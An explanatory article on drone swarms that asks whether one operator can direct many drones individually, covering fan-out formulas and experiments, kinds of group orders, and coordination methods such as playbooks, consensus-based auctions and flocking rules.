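# Drone swarms and the limits of controlling each drone individually

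## What is a drone swarm, and why is it said to be uncontrollable drone by drone?

A drone swarm is a group of drones (uncrewed vehicles, usually aircraft) that coordinate with one another and that a person can direct as a group. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance over large areas, deception and attacks that overwhelm air defences, and the same techniques could be used in search and rescue. Much of the appeal is that one person would direct dozens or hundreds of drones. Today, a military drone generally needs at least one trained person to steer it through all but the simplest tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026), and even a small one can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*.

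This ambition usually comes with the claim that nobody can steer a hundred drones one at a time, and that people will therefore have to direct the group and leave the rest to software.

### What counts as a swarm

The term "drone swarm" has no agreed definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed a working definition of a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively. Some of the experts they cite accept a swarm of two, while others require at least 40. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre (2015) wrote in *Unleash the Swarm* that "a deluge is not a swarm", and Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, likewise treats internal communication and coordination as the defining feature.

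Several things that look like swarms, or that people call swarms, have little or none of this coordination. One is a mass of separately piloted drones. Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, and its president said that "a corresponding number of drone operators" took part. When each drone has its own pilot, people do the coordinating.

Drones in a light show can form a picture by following paths worked out beforehand, whereas a military swarm has to share information and adapt, according to DroneDJ. On 3 February 2026 a Chinese company flew 22,580 drones from a single computer in Hefei, which DroneXL (2026) reported as a record. At an earlier show with 15,947 drones, each one followed a programmed flight path, according to TechRadar's *China smashes drone display world record*. A drone flown this way may carry no information about its neighbours. The word "swarm"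 is used loosely, though. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026) describes a display of 33,615 drones as "distributed control" of "a single swarm", and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an observer who does not know the algorithms may be unable to tell a swarm from a large group of machines that do not cooperate.

Drone light shows demonstrate that large numbers alone do not prevent each drone from having its own instructions. A computer can store a separate flight path for each of 22,580 drones because the choreography does not depend on what a drone finds when it arrives. Individual control becomes difficult when a person has to direct the drones as events unfold.

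A salvo whose members only avoid hitting the same target twice comes close to being a swarm. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile works this way. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, and each later missile attacks the next highest. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings in different colours that mark each drone's place in the queue. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target, but a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may jump the queue, and its followers may go with it. The Straits Times counts both weapons as the simplest level of swarming. Verbruggen uses the term "proto-swarm" for attacks by many systems without internal coordination, which suits Brimstone better than the V2U, since V2U drones react to what their neighbours do. Both weapons coordinate only by sharing out targets, which is too little to count as a swarm in the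 sense used here.

Bates and Quick (2025) used a much stricter definition in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* and found no true swarm anywhere. They count a group as a swarm only if it keeps a shared picture of the situation and adapts as a unit, with no central controller whose loss would stop it. This excludes groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one person's control. Bates runs a company that licenses software for this purpose, so she has a commercial interest in the strict definition. How much a person can direct should also be settled by evidence rather than by definition, so the wider meaning is more useful.

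### Who gives the orders, and what kinds there are

The operator is the person who directs a swarm, called the "swarm commander" in OFFSET, a swarm programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The swarm controller is the software that turns an order to the group into actions for each drone. It may run on one computer or be spread across the drones.

Some orders leave more to that software than others. Suppose an operator at the edge of a small town has 100 camera drones and must find a truck-mounted rocket launcher among the buildings.

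- A **unit order** goes to one particular drone. Drone 41 is to fly to the church tower and film the street to the north.
- A **tactic order** names a behaviour and a place, and software chooses the drones. The operator orders a survey of the school. The swarm controller might pick the eight nearest drones with enough battery and give each a wall or a stretch of roof. When the survey ends, the operator decides what comes next.
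- An **objective order** states a result and leaves the choice and sequence of tactics to the swarm controller. The operator orders the swarm to find the launcher and keep it in view. Whether to start with the school, watch the roads out of town or spread thinly over every street is then up to the software, and so is the moment to drop one plan for another.

The literature classifies swarm commands differently, and its labels can mislead. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe telling a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them as a low-level command. That command already addresses the whole group and names behaviours, so it amounts to a short series of tactic orders. Their example of higher-level intent, from a firefighting scenario, is to isolate the danger, secure a perimeter and clear a path for emergency vehicles. This leaves more to the robots,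 which must work out among themselves what securing a perimeter involves, but a person has still chosen the steps. They also describe a method in which the operator picks from a library of pre-programmed behaviours, which is almost purely a tactic order. In 2020 they judged it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order such as "take that hill".

The Pentagon now wants something close to that. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that translates a commander's intent into machine action (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs a partner organisation in the contest, asked for plain language that conveys "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Effects are results, so he is asking for objective orders. The constraints are bounds, limits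 that people set and the swarm controller may not change.

Setting bounds for a whole swarm can replace some of the detailed planning that people once did. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that when the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. Nobody could write these plans in advance because the drones worked out their paths in the air, so the planners had to assign a box of airspace to the whole group instead.

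An operator can also combine different kinds of orders. In *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021) argue that managing every drone in detail loses many of a swarm's advantages. In one remedy they describe, the operator pilots a single leader drone while the others arrange themselves around it. In another, the operator paints a region on a digital map for the swarm to patrol. They conclude from simulations that piloting a leader suits the short term, while abstract goals suit missions of hours or days.

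### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Once an order has reached the swarm, the work has to be divided among the drones. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to do this, from the most centralised to the least.

Under central control, every drone reports to one planner, which gives each drone its task. In the town, a single computer would hold the map, compare the camera feeds and decide which drone takes which street. The planner can reach a good enough solution quickly, but it needs high-bandwidth links to every drone, and an enemy who destroys it may cripple the swarm. A designer can reduce that risk with a rule for replacing the planner if it is lost, such as having the surviving drone with the lowest tail number take over.

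Hierarchical control puts layers between the controller and most of the drones. The 100 drones might form ten squads, each with a lead drone that takes orders from the controller and assigns streets to the other nine. A squad can react locally without waiting for the controller, but orders take longer to pass down as the group grows.

In coordination by consensus, the drones divide the work without a chief planner by exchanging messages and holding votes or auctions. For the survey of the school, each drone could bid its distance and remaining battery, and the drones with the best bids would get the job. This works over low-bandwidth links, but agreement can be slow because it can take several rounds.

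In emergent coordination, each drone reacts only to its neighbours or to traces that others have left in the environment, much as birds flock and termites build. A rule to keep a certain distance from every other drone would spread the hundred drones over the town without a plan. Because the drones coordinate without sending messages, there are none for jamming to block. The drawback is that nobody can say in advance exactly where a given drone will go.

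Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would reserve the word "swarm" for the consensus and emergent kinds. Policy writers usually include all four, and Scharre expects mixtures, with one method inside a squad and another between squads. None of the four determines what kind of order the operator gives. For example, a central planner and an auction can both carry out an order to survey the school. The word "autonomous" tends to blur the difference between how decentralised a swarm is and how much authority its software has over goals.

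### The argument

Scharre also claimed that as a swarm grows, human control "must shift increasingly to the swarm as a whole", and later writers have taken up this idea. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, a conversation with Margaret Roght (2017), he said that a person who gives each vehicle its next task can handle only a single-digit number of them, just as the leader of an infantry fire team can manage three people but not 20. He said that a person who gives one task to the whole swarm deals with a single thing, whether it contains 50 drones or 1,000, so its size is "basically limitless".

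By 2020 the claim had become stronger. In their executive summary, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of the individual robots in a swarm "both impossible and counterproductive", but in their chapter on command they say only that it becomes increasingly difficult as the number of robots grows.

Laid out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Attention is limited. One person can direct only a few drones at a time.
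2. Links fail. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the operator off from the drones.
3. Events may outrun a person. By the time an operator has understood a situation and answered it, the situation may have changed.
4. Unit orders are therefore infeasible for a large swarm.
5. Only orders to the group remain.
6. The swarm controller must therefore hold goal-level authority, that is, permission to choose or change tactics and intermediate goals without asking the operator.

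In the example of the town, if each of the 100 drones needed a new order only once every five minutes, the operator would have to give one every three seconds. Researchers call the number of robots that one person can direct acceptably the fan-out, and the argument against controlling each drone individually depends on that number being small. More operators would help, and Scharre suggests that one person might watch the health of the vehicles, another set goals and a third approve the use of force. But he argues in *Unleash the Swarm* that having a pilot for every drone would make personnel costs too high and slow operations down.

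Unreliable communications have driven military programmes at least as much as operators' limited attention has. DARPA named its CODE programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, after the problem. In March 2026 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) issued a call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), for groups of at least four drones that can complete missions on their own where communications are denied or limited. These missions include finding and attacking a target, all "under meaningful human command". On speed, Bates and Quick offer a thought experiment in which two sides have 500 drones each. One side flies pre-scripted formations under a single operator. The other side's drones share out targets among themselves and adapt at once, even when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick expect the second side to win.

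Limited attention and unreliable radio links are separate problems. An operator would have too little attention to direct every drone even if the radio worked perfectly, and jamming would be a problem even if there were only one drone. Limited attention restricts how many orders an operator can give, while a dead link blocks any order sent over it, whether to one drone or the whole group.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate inferences, although writers often run them together. An order to survey the school is a tactic order. It names no drone, so it is not a unit order, and the operator has chosen the tactic and the place and will choose the next ones too, so it is not an objective order. Someone could accept that only orders to the group remain and still deny that the software must choose tactics or goals. Step 6 follows from step 5 only if there is a further reason why a series of tactic orders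 would not be enough.

The phrase "the swarm as a whole" makes this gap easy to miss because it covers both kinds of group order. In Scharre's examples, an operator might give a swarm a tactic, such as disperse, encircle or evade, or might tell it to "find enemy targets" and leave the method to the swarm.

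## How many drones can one person direct one at a time?

The number of drones an operator has time to direct depends on how long each drone needs the operator's attention and how long it can then work unattended. If an order takes 15 seconds and the drone can then work unattended for 45, the operator can direct three others before returning to the first, so four drones take up all of the operator's time.

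### The formula for fan-out

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, put this reasoning into general form. A robot's neglect time (NT) is the time it works acceptably without the operator's attention. The interaction time (IT) is what the operator spends on it each time it needs attention. One robot therefore takes up the share IT / (IT + NT) of the operator's time, which in the example is 15 / 60, or a quarter. If one robot takes a quarter of a person's time, four robots take all of it, so fan-out (FO) is this share turned upside down:

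FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" stands for the robot the operator is dealing with while the others work alone. Olsen and Goodrich wrote "interaction effort" instead of "interaction time" because most of the work happens in the operator's head, where nobody can time it directly.

Neglect time is hard to measure too, as Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found a year later. They placed simulated robots at random spots, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept going. The results were much longer than the times for which real users left the robots alone. Users saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, or set it short trips because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from an order until the robot stops making progress or receives another order. Their formula is:

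FO = AT / IT

This equals the earlier formula only if the robot keeps working the whole time the operator is dealing with it. Olsen and Wood write AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so O is 1. Its neglect time is almost zero, so the fan-out is about one car per driver. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so O is 0, but it may then run for months. When O is 1, AT / IT equals NT / IT + 1, the same as before. When O is 0, it equals NT / IT, which is one robot fewer, a difference that hardly matters for a swarm of 100.

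Both formulas leave out waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help at once, one of them has to queue. An operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

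The estimate includes waiting time as well as interaction time because a drone in trouble performs badly until the operator has dealt with it, whatever the cause of the delay. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many drones a given person could handle.

### A hundred drones at 15 seconds an order

In the town example, an operator with 100 camera drones who spends 15 seconds on each needs 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, to attend to them all. Each drone must operate without direction for the other 1,485 seconds, or 24 minutes and 45 seconds. The formula gives the same number of drones, since 1,485 / 15 + 1 = 100. A small quadcopter might need a new battery before its next turn, and the rocket launcher could have left the town by then.

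That round also keeps the operator busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator who stayed within that limit could direct only 70 of the drones. Waiting reduces the number more than that limit does. If each drone waits 15 seconds before the operator turns to it, the operator can direct only 1,485 / 30 + 1, or about 50.

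If one order covers ten drones and still takes 15 seconds, the operator can direct all 100 drones in two and a half minutes. Each group of ten then has to work alone for only two and a quarter minutes, and the interaction time per drone drops to 1.5 seconds. The table shows how the number of drones changes with the time they can work alone, with each order taking 15 seconds.

| Time a drone can work alone | One drone per order | One drone per order, plus 15 seconds' wait | Ten drones per order |
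|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 21 | 11 | 210 |
| 24 minutes 45 seconds | 100 | about 50 | 1,000 |

Engineers at Northrop Grumman relied on the same effect when they built a swarm system for OFFSET. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain that sending one command to many robots cuts the interaction time for each and so raises fan-out. They point to an earlier swarm interface modelled on the computer games *WarCraft* and *StarCraft*, in which a player can command one unit, a group or a whole army. The gain depends on software, however, because an operator who had to work out ten separate flight paths before giving the order would need far longer than 15 seconds.

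### How effort grows with the number of drones

Fan-out is a number for one kind of robot doing one kind of task. Command complexity, which Michael Lewis and his colleagues borrowed from computer science, describes how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish three cases, where n is the number of robots.

The operator's effort is constant, written O(1), when a single command can direct any number of robots. For example, outlining a search area on a map takes the same time for ten drones as for 1,000.

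The work of controlling robots grows in proportion to their number, written O(n), when the operator deals with each one separately, for instance by setting waypoints for every drone. The 25-minute round is an example. If the robots work independently, a commander can handle more robots by adding operators.

When the operator must also coordinate the robots, effort grows faster than the number of robots, which is written O(>n). Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. The operator moves one robot, which turns the box, then has to use the other robot to straighten it, and then has to return to the first. A military example is timing waypoints so that several drones attack at the same moment. Sycara and Lewis consider this form of control extremely difficult even with a few robots.

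The same mission can fall into any of these classes, depending on how much of the coordination the software handles. If the hundred drones in the town only had to film separate streets, the workload of an operator giving unit orders would be O(n). If they had to surround a moving launcher without colliding, the workload with only unit orders would be O(>n), and a second operator would have to coordinate with the first. This strengthens the case against unit orders for swarms in particular, since coordination defines a swarm.

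A swarm that coordinates itself takes the same effort to command however many drones it has. But Sycara and Lewis note that it is hard to give such a swarm anything beyond simple orders, such as moving to a new area, because its designers have fixed its goals and behaviours in advance.

One person can direct hundreds of robots that have no autonomy, making every decision about where they go, by sending them all the same command. The effort does not grow with the number of robots. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014), players of an online game controlled up to 500 simulated robots, and each key press pushed every robot in the same direction. In one task, players used the robots to push an object through an S-shaped maze, and they were fastest with about 130. In another test, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread did better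 than players who saw every robot. This kind of control would be useless for searching a town, because the operator could not send one robot left and another right.

### What the experiments found

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and counting how many were moving on average. Groups of eight raced one another for prize money, because earlier participants who were paid a flat amount had often made little effort. Each person had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze whose unexplored parts were hidden. The three types of robot had the same controls. The simple robot stopped at any obstacle, the bouncing robot tried to work its way past, and the planning robot could detect nearby obstacles and find a route around them. The main test was 64 runs at an obstacle density of 35%. Later races repeated it with fewer obstacles and with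 a smaller display that forced people to scroll.

| Average number of robots kept moving | Simple | Bouncing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
| 22% obstacles | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| 35% obstacles, scrolling display | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |

When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots in another test, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so users could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Across all the tests, average fan-out ranged from 0.89 to 9.09, depending on the robots, the maze and the display.

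Olsen and Wood describe a plateau beyond which more robots bring diminishing returns, but they illustrate it only with a sketch and report no measured value. Measuring it would have required testing one team size after another, which they considered too expensive. Becker and colleagues nevertheless credit them with finding a "plateau" of about eight robots.

Their data also suggest that the formula overestimates how many robots one person can direct when the team is large. All three types of robot had the same controls, so the effort per interaction should have been the same too, and in the main test it roughly was. In the test with different speeds, however, the computed effort for bouncing robots was about 2.5 units when people kept fewer than two robots moving and 3.5 when they kept more than four moving. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to monitoring the team and switching between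 robots. Olsen and Goodrich had already suggested that catching up on each robot's situation is probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. The 15 seconds in the example would therefore probably increase as the fleet grew.

The often-cited figure of 8 to 12 robots has better support. In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues had people run a simulated search for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. Performance rose between 4 and 8 robots and fell between 8 and 12, while workload rose with every increase. They considered this consistent with earlier studies that put the limit for direct control between 8 and 12, but they tried only three team sizes, so the best number could lie anywhere between 4 and 12. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues, from the same group, compared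 people who both steered the robots and searched through their cameras with people who only directed exploration. Results for the combined job followed the same pattern as in 2008, but the two papers describe these results in almost the same words, so the second hardly counts as independent confirmation.

*Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who set waypoints for 12 robots were at or over their limits. At that rate, 100 robots would need at least nine operators. But Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the number of robots grew, so any limit on how many robots one person can direct depends on how much decline the commander will accept.

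In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) identified navigation as the limiting factor and the best candidate for automation. They recommended that software control and coordinate the robots while people search for and identify targets.

Researchers who studied more autonomous weapons found different numbers again. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed studies of one person controlling several vehicles. In one, operators managed up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew themselves and needed people only for decisions about the mission. Another put the limit at eight search munitions, which were not yet operational but were supposed to detect targets and divide up tasks without help. A third put it at five combat drones in an attack on air defences. More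 autonomy did not always mean more vehicles, because the tasks also differed. The reviewers doubted that the figures were meaningfully comparable, since the studies differed in what they counted as control and how much they automated.

### Waiting and watching

Cummings and Mitchell measured how much waiting matters. Twelve people, most with some experience as pilots, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Software gave the operators one of four levels of help. The most basic level showed a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

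When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. Most of the waiting time came from problems that the operator had not noticed, which accounted for 63% of it in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Operators still missed problems when the software fired automatically, and capacity with that version fell by 36%. A version that recommended changes to the schedule was unexpectedly harmful, because people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. With only three people at each level of automation, the experiment is weak evidence for the exact percentages, but better evidence that four drones that fly themselves can overload an operator.

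Software can shorten the queue by showing the operator which robot to help next. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, people did worse when the display showed requests one at a time in order of arrival than when it showed all of them. In a second experiment, the display directed some operators to the quickest repair first. They made fewer false identifications than people who took requests in order of arrival, and missed fewer victims than people who saw the whole queue. Such help makes each round more efficient, but the work still grows with the number of robots.

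*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people keep track of a swarm that changes in size. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by at most two drones between clips. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 that changed by up to 16.

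Viewers tended to find a swarm of a given size more tiring if the previous one had been slightly larger, and less tiring if it had been slightly smaller. Larger changes removed this effect on workload, but accuracy dropped after a large increase. The workload effect would mean that when a swarm loses drones one after another, the operator's workload does not fall as quickly as the number of drones. The effects of small changes were modest. Hunt and colleagues did not look for a maximum swarm size, which they consider impractical to set for all tasks. Their participants, recruited online, watched the swarms but gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this watching, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

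The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small civilian drones, known as Part 107, allow a pilot to fly only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Because the agency can waive it, the limit is a safety default rather than an estimate of how many drones a person can manage.

### What the limit rules out

Whether one person can direct 100 drones one at a time therefore depends mostly on how long each drone can be left alone. If the drones in the town needed new instructions after five minutes and each order took 15 seconds, one operator could direct 21 of them. Directing 100 would take five operators, even if no drone ever had to wait for its next order. If each drone only had to hover over a street corner and film it for half an hour, one operator could position all 100 individually, provided the batteries lasted.

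That arrangement would fail as soon as something happened, because fan-out is an average and drones in the same town are likely to need new orders at the same time. If the launcher appeared and the operator had to move 30 drones to follow it, the last drone would get its order seven and a half minutes after the sighting. One operator therefore can't rely on unit orders when many drones must react to events within a few minutes. Unit orders are still feasible for slow or static tasks, and for a few drones in a large swarm that need individual attention while software controls the rest.

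Taranta and colleagues concluded from the figure of 8 to 12 robots that a large attacking swarm needs higher-level commands instead of direct control of each robot. The experiments support giving a swarm orders for tactics, but they do not show that software must also choose those tactics. The planning robots in Olsen and Wood's maze raised fan-out from 1.46 to 5.11 because they could find their way around nearby obstacles, but people still chose every destination.

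## How does an order to the group become the action of each drone?

An order to the group doesn't name individual drones, so software has to decide what each one does. If the operator in the town marks ten buildings on a map and orders the swarm to survey them, the swarm controller must work out what a survey involves, split it into jobs, assign each job to a drone, plan the routes and keep the drones from hitting one another. If a drone crashes halfway through, the others have to take over its jobs.

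### From the order to the motors

The swarm controller first matches the word "survey" in the order to a routine that programmers have written, and fills in whatever the operator did not specify, such as flying height and camera angle. The routine then divides the work into jobs. If it treats every building as four walls and a roof, ten buildings make 50 jobs.

Each job then needs a drone. Choosing the nearest one can fail because the same drone may be nearest to several walls, or two drones may each calculate that they are nearest to the same wall. Any of the four kinds of coordination that Scharre describes, from a central planner to simple rules that each drone follows, can resolve these conflicts.

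Once a drone has a job, it plans a route. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six ways of sharing out work in simulation. Every simulated robot finds its path with A*, a standard method for finding short routes on a map. Before a robot enters a square of the map, it announces that it will and waits briefly. If another robot occupies or has claimed the square, the first one waits, looks for another route or sets that target aside for a while. Lott and Honary let these announcements through even in runs where they deleted up to 70% of the other messages, so their results do not show how well the robots would avoid collisions under jamming.

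Warnings between robots can also be lost in practice. Taranta and colleagues describe another team's system in OFFSET in which robots could exchange messages only through fixed access points. Two neighbouring robots could warn each other only if both had a working link to an access point. Among buildings they sometimes lacked one, which raised the risk of collision. Taranta and colleagues instead used a mesh network, in which robots send messages directly to one another and relay them for others.

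In the last step, a flight controller on each drone turns the planned path into motor speeds. It corrects those speeds many times a second, far too fast for an operator to take part.

### Beal's dilemma

The operator may well care which side of a building the drones approach from or how closely they bunch together, but doesn't need to control motor speeds. In *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms*, Beal (2012) wrote that operators need precise control over how a swarm carries out its mission, but that controlling vehicles one at a time does not scale. Software that performed whole tasks by itself didn't solve this problem, because it was hard to adapt to the job at hand and gave people little say.

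Beal proposed copying military command, in which an officer tells a unit to move, spread out or split up without placing each soldier. He thought existing methods could already carry out an order such as "spread out and advance 200 meters", but that it was unreasonable to expect them to handle "take that hill" any time soon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli used the same example eight years later.

Beal put two layers of software between the operator's orders and the vehicles. One changes a vehicle's course when it comes too close to an obstacle or another vehicle. The other takes a vehicle out of the mission when it needs fuel or repairs. Both override the operator, so a vehicle that the operator has neglected or misdirected may achieve nothing, but it should at least stay out of danger. But the operator has to plan manoeuvres that still work when some vehicles are missing.

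Operators can also transfer all or part of a unit to each other. In Beal's imagined forest fire, one operator directs the scouting drones and two others each control a unit that sprays fire retardant. When the scouts find a new fire, one of the retardant operators sends half his unit there and transfers the other half to his colleague. The operators decide where each unit goes and what formation it flies in, without having to choose individual drones.

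### A playbook of named tactics

A playbook is a library of named tactics with adjustable settings. The term comes from team sports, where a coach calls a play and the players already know their parts. To survey the ten buildings, the operator would choose "survey" from the library and mark the buildings. The operator could also set the number of drones, the height and a time limit, or accept the defaults. The operator can therefore call a play in a few seconds during a mission or spend much longer specifying it beforehand.

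The software determines how to carry out the play. Taranta and colleagues built a system in which each tactic consists of basic robot behaviours, called primitives, which use algorithms that interact with the hardware. This lets people who do not know robotics software write new tactics by combining existing parts. OFFSET's own tactics had the same structure.

How much the drones must communicate depends on the method used to carry out each play, not on the playbook itself. One survey play might use an auction and another a central planner.

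Playbooks fail when the situation calls for a play that nobody has written. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) object in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human–Swarm Systems* that playbooks confine the operator to predefined commands. Switching plays can also be a problem. Taranta and colleagues note that ROS2swarm, a software package for groups of robots, could not change tactics without restarting the robots' software.

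### Sharing out the jobs by auction

When drones bid for jobs, one robot sometimes acts as auctioneer. The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) describes a system in which the auctioneer also checks whether the winner finishes the job. This gives some protection if a robot fails, but the auctioneer itself may fail.

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, dispensed with the auctioneer. Their consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA, is still a widely used standard of comparison, according to *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). It alternates between two phases:

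1. Each drone builds a bundle, an ordered list of jobs it claims. It adds the job for which it can make the best bid, then the next best, but only where its bid beats the best one it knows of.
2. The drones exchange their lists of winning bids with those in radio range. Whoever has the best bid for a job keeps it. A drone that loses a job also gives up every job it added to the bundle later, because its bids for those assumed that it would do the lost job as well.

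For example, suppose drones A, B and C hover above a straight street, 350, 500 and 1,000 metres from its western end. The school is at 400 metres, the church at 700 and the station at 1,400. To keep the example short, each drone can claim at most two buildings and add them only to the end of its route. A drone's bid for a building is the total distance it will have flown when it gets there, so the lowest bid wins.

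| Round | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | After the drones exchange bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School 50, church 350 | School 100, church 400 | Church 300, school 600 | A has the school, C has the church |
| 2 | School 50, station 1,050 | Church 200, station 900 | Church 300, station 1,000 | A has the school, B has the church and the station |
| 3 | School 50 | Church 200, station 900 | Station 400 | A has the school, B has the church, C has the station |

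In the first round, B plans to visit the school and then the church, but loses both. Without the school on its route, B can fly straight to the church, and its new bid of 200 beats C's 300. C's bid of 1,000 for the station had included a detour to the church, so C lowers that bid to 400 after losing the church. If C had kept its old bid, B would have kept the station, and the swarm would have reached its last building after 900 metres of flying instead of 400.

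Suppose B crashes on its way to the church. A and C still have its winning bid of 200 in their tables, and neither can beat it, so nobody goes to the church. The software has to detect that B has gone silent and delete its bids. A can then bid 350 to visit the church after the school, while C's best bid is 1,100 because it would go to the station first. But if B has gone silent only because a building is blocking its signal, both A and B will visit the church.

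In such an auction, the operator specifies the jobs, and the software decides which drone does each one and in what order. CBBA treats each job as independent of the others, so it might send two drones to alternate walls of one building. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm* proposes letting drones bid for groups of neighbouring jobs instead.

Auctions depend heavily on communication. Lott and Honary used four simulated robots and ten targets to test a version of CBBA for drones that do not exchange messages in step. The robots had to agree on a complete plan before any moved. When every message arrived, they settled on a stable plan in 98 of 100 trials. When half the messages were lost, they found a complete plan without conflicts in 35 trials and kept to it in only nine.

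Two rival methods produced stable plans in all 100 trials despite the same losses. In one of them, which uses no bids, each robot works out the best assignment for the whole team and then carries out its own part. The robots don't need to negotiate as long as they all start with the same information. They did in this test, because every robot knew where all the others and all the targets were. Drones in a town with patchy radio links could have different information about which drones are still flying.

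Failing to agree in advance did less damage once the robots could move. In a second set of simulations, they kept bidding as they travelled, and a robot crossed a target off its list only after reaching it or receiving a message that another robot was there. A lost message therefore tended to send two robots to the same target rather than leave it unvisited. Averaged over 24 kinds and degrees of message loss, the longest route that any robot travelled was 26.9 steps with the CBBA variant, about 10% more than with the best method. Duplicate visits only waste time in a survey, where two drones might film the same wall, but they would matter more in an attack. Lott and Honary also cite earlier studies in which poor networks left some tasks with no robot.

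The method of assignment also affects the balance between finishing quickly and saving battery power, and the programmer sets that balance unless the operator has a setting for it. In 68 layouts where every method Lott and Honary compared reached a stable plan, one method had a median longest route of 22.5 steps and a team total of 70. Another had a longest route of 40 steps but a team total of only 51.5. The first would finish the survey sooner, but the second would use less battery power overall.

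### Flocking by local rules

Drones can also coordinate without anyone assigning jobs. In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds animated flocks of simulated birds, which he called boids, using only three rules. Each boid avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and moves towards their average position. A common way to apply the rules to a drone is to add them up:

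acceleration = *a* × (push away from close neighbours) + *b* × (neighbours' average velocity − own velocity) + *c* × (neighbours' average position − own position)

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how tight the flock is. The formula doesn't include a destination, so the programmer has to add a term that pulls each drone towards a point the operator chooses. Alternatively, the operator can pilot a leader drone, a method that Saffre and colleagues found suited to the short term. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the swarm may lose its leaders and the operator may have to pick new ones mid-mission.

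The software controls only how each drone moves relative to its neighbours. Drones that cannot detect one another with cameras or other sensors need only short broadcasts of position and speed from nearby drones.

These rules would be a poor way to survey ten buildings. A flock could fly to the school, but the rules include no way to record which walls the drones have filmed or to divide the flock among the other nine buildings. If the weight on the pull towards neighbours is too low, an obstacle may split the flock permanently, and if it is too high, the drones bunch up. Even with suitable weights, an operator can break the flock into pieces by giving a new command before it has settled, and predicting how the group will behave is also difficult.

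### Shaping where the swarm should be

Beal's proposal uses a vector field, which assigns a direction and a speed to every point on the map. Each vehicle follows the direction and speed at its own position. The operator sets properties of a whole unit, such as its centre, density and shape. The software turns each setting into a field and adds the fields together. In one simulation with 100 vehicles, two units moved slowly apart while each kept a long, thin shape, and together they formed a chevron.

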